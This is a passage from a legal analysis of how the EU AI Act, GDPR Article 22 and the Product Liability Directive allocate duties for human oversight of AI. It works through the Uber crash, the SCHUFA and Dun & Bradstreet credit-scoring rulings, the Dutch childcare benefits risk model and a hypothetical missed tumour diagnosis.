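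This is the kind of cooperation that Article 25(4) is meant to secure before a system goes into use. Information alone would not have been enough, since Uber already knew that Volvo's braking was off. Uber needed engineering help to keep the braking on, which the Act would count as "technical access and other assistance". The crash also suggests adding an item to the list for the emergency-call system. A provider that can halt a supplier's part also needs to know which protections that will disable.

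The criminal case focused on the driver. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The prosecutor's office did not explain its reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Fortune (2019) reports that the prosecutor wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. If she completes probation, a court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour, according to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

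The overseer was therefore the only person convicted, although the NTSB had found serious failings in how Uber designed and organised the oversight. The AI Act places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the employee who watches the system, but it does not protect that employee from prosecution under a member state's criminal law.

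## A credit score that decides the lender's answer

Uber designed its system and employed the person who was supposed to correct it. In consumer lending, one company often calculates a credit score and another decides on the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The court was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the ruling predates the AI Act, but the two companies divided their work much as a provider and a deployer do.

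SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

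The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

### Why the score itself was a decision

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent.

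The judges applied this test to the score rather than to the loan refusal. They held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

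On this reasoning, the score has already determined the bank's answer by the time an employee reads it and refuses the loan. The CJEU did not need to examine how the bank's staff had handled OQ's application, and it did not do so.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, found it less obvious that a score is a decision, and noted that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about what lenders do with the score. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not when it goes to a shop that treats it as one factor among several. SCHUFA may not know which kind of customer it has. The judgment also sets no threshold for how often a lender must refuse people with low scores, so it is unclear whether a score would count as a decision if a lender refused 70% of them.

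### The gap the judges wanted to avoid

If the lender's answer were the only decision, SCHUFA's score would count as mere preparation and Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover it. The lender might also avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal and arguing that the refusal was not "solely" automated. The Court of Justice does not discuss such an employee in its judgment, but it warns that companies could circumvent Article 22 when three parties are involved.

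Even if the lender's refusal fell under Article 22, OQ would have had trouble getting an explanation. People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it, but the lender generally does not have this information, and SCHUFA, which does, would not have had to give it to her.

The ruling did not ban credit scores, and the Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, partly because the German provision regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU did not decide whether the contract exception could apply to a scoring company, which usually has no contract with the applicant. Such a company could argue that the exception covers a contract with "a data controller", which might include the lender.

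### What the scoring company must explain

In the next case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her indicated a very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

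An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court wanted the agency to disclose much more: the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For example, the agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address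 for two more years.

A company cannot refuse an explanation just because its system is complex or contains trade secrets. If it believes the information is protected, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

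### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a digital omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the proposal would permit solely automated decisions for the performance of a contract even if a human could make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

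Member states partly met this objection. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the fact that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, still contained a recital under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The recital would make the contract exception easier to use, but it would leave the central holding in SCHUFA intact because it would not change what counts as a decision.

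The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. Negotiations between the two can start only then, so Article 22 still has the wording that the CJEU interpreted.

### Provider and deployer in credit scoring

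Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. Suppose a scoring company licenses such a system to a bank, whose loan officers use it to assess applicants. The company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the loan officers are the overseers.

The roles are less clear if the company calculates the scores itself and sells only the results, as SCHUFA did. It is then a deployer as well as the provider, because it uses its own system under its own authority. Whether the bank is also a deployer depends on what it means to "use" a system. A bank that enters an applicant's details and triggers the calculation arguably uses the system, while one that buys a finished report arguably uses only the output. Article 2 of the Act makes this distinction when it extends the law to foreign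 companies whose systems' output is used in the EU.

If the bank is not a deployer, Article 26 requires the scoring company, but not the bank, to have an overseer. The company's overseer could notice that scores had dropped suddenly for people in one town. But that person would never see the loan applications, and the Act would not require the bank to train the officers who do.

The definition of a deployer does not limit a system to one deployer. Treating both companies as deployers would avoid the problem, at least when the bank requests the score for a particular applicant. The CJEU's concern about gaps in protection supports this reading by analogy, but the judges were interpreting a different law.

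### What Article 86 requires of the lender

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify these systems as high-risk start to apply.

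A bank could explain that it refuses loans below a score of 600, that the applicant scored 560, and that the loan officer also considered her income and existing debts. But it could explain why she scored 560 only if the scoring company had told it. This depends partly on the provider, because Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

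Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an applicant can use the GDPR to ask the scoring company how it arrived at a score that effectively decided the loan. She may still need Article 86 to learn what the bank did with that score. Article 86 is most useful when a loan officer really weighs the evidence, because the decision may then fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still rest partly on the system's output.

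However, the right to an explanation under Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer". If the scoring company is the only deployer and the bank takes the decision, the bank could claim that it owes no explanation. The scoring company could argue, as SCHUFA did, that it decided nothing. A court could apply the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment and treat the score as the company's decision, but the applicant would still not learn how the bank had weighed the score.

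### How the two laws test human involvement

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Was the decision in fact automated? | Did the provider design effective oversight, and did the deployer staff it? |
| Systems covered | Any automated processing of personal data, including a simple formula | High-risk AI systems |
| Human role | Reconsiders an automated decision when the person asks | Monitors the system and can override it during use |
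| Start date | May 2018 | December 2027 for credit scoring |

Suppose a bank's loan officers are well trained, have a working override and spend 15 minutes on each application. Of 1,000 applicants with low scores, they refuse 980. The provider and the bank may well have complied with the AI Act, although an authority could ask why the officers so rarely disagree with the score. Under the GDPR, the main question is whether the score determined the refusals. If the officers looked at little else, it probably did, however well trained they were. If they checked each applicant's income and debts and independently reached the same conclusion, the score may not have been decisive.

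A second bank lets software refuse everyone below the cut-off. This can be lawful under the GDPR if an exception applies and the bank provides the required safeguards, such as letting applicants ask for a person to reconsider the refusal. Under the AI Act, the bank also needs an overseer who can detect problems and intervene even if no applicant complains.

Baum and Laux observe that many people read Article 22 as requiring a person whose involvement is necessary for any decision. In their terms, an employee who must sign every refusal is such a person, even if the signature is routine. After SCHUFA, a lender and its scoring company would be unwise to rely on that signature, because the automated decision may have happened before the file reaches the employee.

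The GDPR may also be the only protection for some applicants after December 2027, because its Article 22, unlike the AI Act, has no exemption for old systems.

### What follows for Article 14(3)

The SCHUFA judgment does not change who carries out which oversight measure under the AI Act. The bank remains responsible for its own staffing even if the scoring company makes an automated decision under the GDPR. The company must design its system for oversight whether or not its score counts as a decision, because Article 14 also covers high-risk systems that only make recommendations.

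The ruling is more relevant to what a provider can assume about the deployer. Suppose the scoring company writes in its instructions that "the lender makes the final decision", although it knows that lenders refuse almost everyone with a low score. That sentence contains no measure that anyone can carry out. Since the company knows that lenders rely heavily on the score, it should plan for this under Article 14(2). It could build in a warning when a score is based on old or incomplete data, and instruct lenders to check income and current debts before they refuse anyone with a low score.

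The company has its own reason to want lenders to follow such instructions, because its score is less likely to count as an automated decision under the GDPR if they really weigh other evidence. But the CJEU looked at what lenders do with a score, so even good instructions would not help if lenders ignored them. The company could require lenders by contract to report how many low-scoring applicants they accept and what evidence changed their minds. A high refusal rate alone would be weak evidence that lenders are ignoring the instructions, since the scores may be accurate.

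Some errors need a person at both the scoring company and the bank to resolve them. If SCHUFA's records attribute a stranger's unpaid debt to an applicant, a loan officer can disregard the score but cannot correct it, so the next lender will receive the same score. When a scoring company relies on the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions, the applicant must be able to obtain human intervention from someone at that company. The AI Act does not expressly require this person and the loan officer to work together, but a provider could arrange it under Article 14(3) by building a button that lets the loan officer dispute an entry and puts the refusal on hold. The bank could then instruct its officers to use the button and wait for the corrected score.

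## A benefits agency that built its own risk model

A public authority can build a system and also be its only user, whereas a scoring company and a bank are separate organisations. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, used its own risk model to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefit its officials should check by hand. Parliament, the data protection authority and the agency itself later examined the model and the officials' reviews. None of them applied the AI Act, because the agency had stopped using the model before the Act existed.

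### How the model picked applications

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount after the year ends. Parents who received too much have to repay the difference. The agency's director said the model was meant to catch mistakes early and so spare parents large repayments, according to a July 2020 report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority.

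Software calculated each benefit and drafted a decision, and once a month it turned the drafts into formal decisions. Shortly before this monthly step, the model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. It had learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

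One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score in combination with other indicators, but was not enough on its own for a high score. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The agency dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes, not for legal reasons.

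Dropping it did not solve the problem. The agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), cites an earlier analysis of an indicator called "leeftijd-BSN", apparently the age of the applicant's citizen service number. This indicator also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

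### What the reviewers could see

An official, rather than the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit. The agency therefore had the kind of arrangement the Spanish guide recommends for high-risk uses, in which a person approves each result.

However, the officials could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax authority confirmed to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that they did not know why the system had selected a case. Their screens did show some applicants' second nationality, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The agency did not need this information for its work, but the government denies that officials selected people on that basis.

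Knowing that a file was high-risk was enough to make these officials suspicious, and without the reasons they had no way of judging whether the suspicion was justified. This weakens the argument that hiding the reasons may help an official look at the file impartially. An official who kept seeing "not Dutch" among the reasons might also have objected.

### The harm and the part the review played in it

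Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies largely on official inquiries, describes what happened to parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud. A family could lose all its childcare benefit over a missing signature, including what it had already received. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If parents owed more than €3,000 and an official had labelled them fraudsters, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some parents divorced. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

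The model was only one cause of the harm, and Amnesty International does not blame it for everything. The tax authority also applied the law very strictly and investigated whole childcare agencies for fraud. According to the benefits agency's study, the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. About 12% of the childcare applications ended with the label of intent or gross negligence. Of the more than 80,000 people selected, the state has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal.

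Amnesty also writes that parents selected by the model had their benefit suspended immediately. According to the agency's more precise account, new applicants had to wait for their first payment, while people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until the review was over.

The agency wanted to know whether officials treated files selected by the model more harshly than files selected in other ways. Staff who had never worked on the model's files recorded what officials had done in 2,400 cases, half of them selected by the model, and two professors checked the method and results. The comparison showed no sign of harsher treatment. Officials had even phoned the applicant or a third party, such as a childcare centre, more often in the model's cases (140 of 1,200, against 83 of 1,200).

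This result offers limited reassurance because the agency also considered the comparison files high-risk, so officials may have been equally harsh with both. The comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable, and nobody assessed whether the decisions were right. The study also found one disadvantage for people the model had selected. After reviewing their childcare files, officials were more likely to add a marker that sent all the parent's later applications and changes to manual review (233 of 600 cases, against 186 of 600 comparison cases). The agency's guidance on when to use this marker was unclear.

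Showing the officials more information would have solved only part of the problem. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to stop benefits. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the authority had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. In the AI Act's terms, these were mainly the deployer's failures, because they concerned what the organisation expected of its reviewers.

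### Two fines for misusing data

In November 2021, the regulator fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) lists three unlawful practices: keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file, using nationality in the risk model, and using it to look for organised fraud. The last two were also discriminatory. The minister, who was legally responsible for the agency's data processing, accepted the findings. Out-Law News' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* adds that the regulator set aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach for such fines.

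In April 2022, the regulator fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list covered more than benefits, so it included more people (DutchNews, 2022). An internal investigation had found that tax officials had been told to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

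Both fines were for misusing personal data. The agency's use of nationality in the model would have been just as unlawful even if officials had known the reasons for every score and reviewed each file perfectly.

### The same model under the AI Act

For the rest of this section, suppose the agency puts the same model into service in January 2028, a month after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems take effect.

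The model would probably be high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The model's score estimates whether an application is correct, and a high score delays the payment, which weakens any argument that the model only picks files and officials do the evaluating. The exemption for preparatory tasks would not apply, because it excludes systems that profile people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens classified the model as profiling under the GDPR, and the AI Act uses the same definition.

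The Act's definition of "putting into service", in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, includes supplying a system "for own use". The agency would therefore be both provider and deployer, like the insurer with its pricing agent, and would be responsible for both types of oversight measure. It would have to build a screen that shows officials the reasons for a score and give them enough time to use it.

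The benefits agency is no longer part of the tax authority. If the tax authority built the next model and supplied it to the agency, the tax authority might be the provider and the agency only the deployer, even though both belong to the finance ministry. The ministry should settle in writing who holds each role before anyone uses the model.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

As a public body, the agency would have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first used the model. It would have to describe:

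- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how it implements human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The points about groups and risks might have made the biggest difference in the Dutch case. The agency would have had to consider how the model would affect applicants without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before it used the model.

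The oversight requirement in Article 27(1)(e) is weaker when the deployer has written the instructions itself. If the agency's instructions do not mention showing officials the reasons for a score, it can truthfully report that it implements every measure in them. The market surveillance authority receives the results and may notice the omission, but the Act does not require it to approve the assessment before the agency starts using the model.

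The Digital Omnibus lets deployers refer to, or copy from, their data protection impact assessment where it already covers a point, which saves work if that assessment exists. The Dutch agency adopted one for its risk model only in March 2021, eight months after permanently shutting the model down. The agency appears to be more careful now. In December 2024, it was piloting a new model to select housing benefit files, and was collecting data to complete both a human rights assessment and a data protection assessment before putting the model into regular use.

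artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* lists the breaches subject to the Act's €15 million ceiling on fines, and a deployer's failure to carry out the assessment under Article 27 is not among them. Member states have to set their own penalties for this breach.

### What an authority can order

Parents could complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. If the authority has sufficient reason to believe that the model endangers fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to investigate. If it finds a breach, it must order the responsible organisation to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the organisation does not comply, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. Article 20 also requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system as soon as it has reason to think that it breaks the rules.

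Withdrawal and recall are designed for products that a company sells to others. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system "in the supply chain" from reaching the market, and recall as returning or disabling a system "made available to deployers". A model that an agency built for itself has no supply chain, and the agency has not supplied it to anyone. The authority would do better to order a correction, such as requiring the agency to display the reasons for each score and to stop using the scores until it does. Families would still get their money in the meantime, because the software that calculates and pays benefits works without the risk model.

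Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents about the system through the market surveillance authority. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the organisation directly for documents. None of these orders compensates the parents, who would have to rely on liability law or a compensation scheme.

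### How high the fines can go

Breaches of Article 16, which requires providers to comply with Article 14, and of Article 26, which covers deployers, carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Article 14 itself is not on the list of breaches that carry this fine. The same maximum applies to failures to cooperate with other companies under Article 25.

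| Invented company | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software group | €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| Large company with lower turnover | €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap company | €100 million | €3 million | €3 million |
| Small company | €8 million | €240,000 | €240,000 |

Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but are not yet large. Before the Omnibus, the company in the third row would have faced a maximum fine of €15 million. The maximum is now a fifth of that, though poor oversight by a company of this size can harm just as many people.

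These are maximums. When setting a fine, the authority must consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, whether the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, and which technical and organisational measures it had taken. It must also take into account fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, such as any fine the agency has received from the data protection authority.

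The maximum fine for a benefits agency would be €15 million, because it is not a company with a turnover. The limit may be much lower in some member states, since Article 99(8) lets each one decide to what extent authorities can fine public bodies. The Dutch data protection fines show that a regulator can fine a ministry, but the ministry pays with public money. An order to change the screen or stop using the scores would probably help future applicants more than a fine.

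### When the AI Office is in charge

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for some, including systems built on a general-purpose AI model if the same company or corporate group developed both. There are exceptions for some sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

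A national authority would supervise the Dutch risk model because it was not built on a general-purpose model. Suppose instead that a technology company trains its own language model, builds a system on it for checking benefit applications, and sells that system to a city. The AI Office supervises the company, and the national authority supervises the city. If the oversight fails, the AI Office can examine the design of the screen and the national authority can examine the officials' working conditions, but neither can act against both organisations.

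The new Article 75(2a) lets the national authority send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate the company. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is a long time for a family waiting for a benefit, though the national authority can deal with the city in the meantime.

For systems it supervises, the AI Office can fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99(4), and can add daily penalties until the company complies. The provision on its fines refers to Article 99(3) to (7) but not to paragraph 8, which covers public bodies. If a government trained its own language model and built a benefits system on it, which few are likely to do soon, the AI Office could therefore argue that national limits on fining public bodies do not bind it.

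### A measure that nobody identified

Which party an authority can pursue depends on how the oversight failed. Suppose a software company sells a model like the Dutch one to a city, so that the two roles are separate, and a national authority supervises both the company and the city.

If the company never considered showing officials the reasons for a score, the authority can pursue the company under Article 16. An inspector can easily get the evidence by reading the technical documentation and looking at the screen. The authority does not have to prove that any family lost money.

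The city has not breached Article 26(1) by omitting a measure that is not in the instructions. But if its officials complained for months that they could not understand the flags, and the city kept using the system without addressing the problem, it may have breached its duty to monitor the system. The officials' emails would be the best evidence of this. In the Dutch case, there was no separate provider, so the agency would be responsible for both the missing explanation and its own failure to notice the problem.

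### A measure that nobody carried out

Dutch law required officials to ask parents for missing information, send a reminder if they did not reply, and stop the benefit only after the deadline in the reminder had passed. The agency's study counted 221 parents in the childcare files selected by the model who had not replied or not replied fully. Officials had sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In some of its procedures, the agency stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder. Officials sent even fewer reminders in the comparison group (14 of 197), so the problem was not specific to the model.

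Dutch administrative law required the reminder, which was not an AI oversight measure. But if the company's instructions required it before anyone acted on a flag, and the city's officials left it out in 150 of 221 cases, the authority could compare the instructions with the letters and pursue the city under Article 26(1). A shortage of staff would hardly excuse the city, because software can send reminders automatically.

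The company is at fault if the missing measure was supposed to be built into the software. For example, the company might state in its documentation that the software prevents anyone from stopping a benefit before the reminder period ends, even though its programmers never finished that function. If they did finish it and the city switched it off against the instructions, the city is at fault again. Logs and the software's version history should show which happened.

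### A measure that did not work

A breach is hardest to prove when the company displays the reasons, the city trains its officials and sends every reminder, and the officials still stop benefits that families are entitled to. Article 14 does not guarantee that overseers will catch every mistake, so a few wrong decisions do not establish a breach.

The Dutch figures show how hard it is to measure whether a review works. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of the cases the model selected. That could mean the model was good at finding mistakes, or that officials punished trivial ones. In the sample of childcare files selected by the model, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. This suggests many decisions were wrong, but people with a strong case are more likely to object, and the sample was not meant to be representative.

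A better test would mix randomly chosen applications with the flagged ones, without telling the officials which are which. If they cut the benefit in 65% of the flagged cases and 10% of the random ones, the model is detecting a real difference between applications. If they cut it in 60% of both, the high rate is probably due to the officials' strictness. Independent experts would then have to recheck some of the files to find out how many of the cuts were correct.

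With such results, the authority could pursue the company if it had never tested the measure or had sold the system despite bad test results. It could pursue the city if officials worked under much worse conditions than those in the company's test, such as having to close 60 files a day instead of 20. The city would also be at fault if it saw two-thirds of objections succeed and did not investigate. If the documents leave doubts, a body that protects fundamental rights can ask the authority to organise a technical test under Article 77(3).

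The company and the city may both have complied with the Act. The authority then cannot fine anyone, but under Article 82 it can still order changes to a compliant system that endangers fundamental rights.

When one agency is both provider and deployer, the authority knows which organisation to pursue but depends on it for nearly all the evidence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm that the model had used nationality before March 2016, because the agency had not documented the earlier training. It also could not establish how often the agency had searched its records by nationality, because an official had deleted the searches. Under the AI Act, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but deployers generally have to keep logs for only six months, so the agency could delete the log of a January review before a court hears the parent's appeal in the autumn.

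## A hospital patient harmed after a missed diagnosis

Fines and corrective orders do not compensate an injured person. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that looks for tumours in lung scans. In March 2029, the system marks a patient's scan as clear, and the radiologist accepts the result. Eleven months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was present on the first scan and has since spread. The patient can no longer work. Earlier treatment would have avoided all of her lost income and care costs, which total €300,000.

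In this invented example, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the overseer. No court has yet applied the new liability rules to such a case, so the analysis is based mainly on the text of the rules.

The AI Act gives the patient no claim for damages. She also cannot demand an explanation under Article 86, because that right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and diagnostic software is normally high-risk as a product under Annex I. She has to claim compensation from the software company under product liability law, or from the hospital under national law on negligence and medical treatment.

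### How the AI Act applies to medical devices

Diagnostic software is a medical device. In the Omnibus, the European Union left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, so Article 14 will apply to them directly from 2 August 2028.

Most diagnostic software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. Under the amended Article 43(3), this check must cover the AI Act's requirements too. The notified body will therefore examine the oversight measures before any hospital buys the system, whereas the insurer with the pricing agent could assess its own measures.

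The Commission may still limit Article 14 where medical device law gives equal protection, but this would change little for the patient, because the liability rules refer to safety requirements in any EU law.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a bigger change, a revision of the medical device rules that would move medical devices to Section B, as the Omnibus did with machinery. If that part became law, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply to them directly. Medical device law would have to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, including human oversight by design, but it would not have to include the hospital's duty to assign trained people.

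The company first sold the system in January 2029, so the old-system exemption does not apply. If the company had sold the same model before August 2028 and not changed its design significantly, the exemption would apply. The patient could then still claim compensation, but she could not base her claim on a breach of the AI Act.

### A claim against the software company

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the hospital's computers or online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the provider is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the system's importer or the provider's authorised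 representative.

The company would have a weak defence if it argued that a wrong result on a screen is only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. That exclusion concerns the content of files such as e-books, and the Directive names AI systems as software that can cause damage when it runs.

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from 9 December.) An older system counts as new if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it after that date.

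The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough on their own, so a rejected job applicant or an overcharged insurance customer could not use it. The patient's €300,000 results from a physical injury, so all of it qualifies. Whether she also receives money for pain and suffering depends on national law.

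She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the system went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### When missing oversight makes the software defective

A missed tumour does not by itself make the software defective. A system that finds 94 of every 100 tumours misses six, and radiologists miss some too. Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts assess what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what this patient or her radiologist expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use, safety requirements and, for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The Directive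 gives a smoke alarm as an example of such a product, and a tumour detector is arguably similar.

The patient moved during her scan, which can blur the image. Suppose the company's tests had shown that the system finds 94 of 100 tumours on sharp scans but only 70 of 100 on blurred ones. The company could have built in a warning for blurred scans, but instead it wrote in the manual that "patient movement may affect results".

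The patient could argue that anyone would expect a cancer detector to warn when its result is unreliable, especially if the company could easily have added such a warning. She could also argue that Article 14 of the AI Act required the warning, because overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Directive, a court must presume a defect if she shows that the system breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of injury she suffered. Article 14 should qualify, since it names the protection of health as an aim of oversight.

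She would have difficulty proving the breach. Article 14 does not mention blurred scans, and the company would say it made oversight effective in other ways. A missing log function would be easier to prove, and recital 46 of the Directive expressly says the presumption covers it.

The manual's sentence about patient movement probably would not protect the company from liability. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 31 that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Instructions still matter, because courts must consider them and the AI Act lets providers leave suitable measures to deployers. If the system had flagged blurred scans and the instructions had required a second radiologist to read them, the two measures together might have made it safe enough. But a radiologist can't tell from the manual's sentence which scans it concerns or what to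 do about them.

The company also cannot assume that radiologists will always pay full attention. Recital 31 counts a machine operator's foreseeable lack of concentration as part of a product's foreseeable use, and the same reasoning should apply to automation bias. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an economic model of liability for human oversight, cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

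The company has a defence if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This would hardly work for a weakness that its own tests had found. Approval by a notified body is not a defence. The Directive exempts only defects caused by complying with legal requirements, and no law required the company to leave out the warning.

### How the patient can prove her claim

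The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but the software company holds most of the evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, Article 9 of the Directive entitles her to a court order for the relevant evidence. This should include the technical documentation, in which the company had to assess what oversight measures the system needed. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document, and it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the company does not disclose what it must, the court presumes that the system was defective.

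On causation, the company would argue that the radiologist would have missed the tumour even with a warning. The company's own test results could settle this. Suppose the AI missed 20 tumours on blurred scans, and radiologists who saw the warning found 16 of them, while those who didn't see it found 5. The warning would then probably have helped this patient too.

Two presumptions can help her if there are no such results. Once she has established the defect, the court must presume the causal link if her injury is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning can be a source of this difficulty, and she can establish the difficulty without explaining how the AI works. The company can rebut both presumptions.

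A company that never tested its oversight measures has no damaging test results to disclose, but it also has little evidence to rebut a presumption and may have breached the AI Act's risk management rules.

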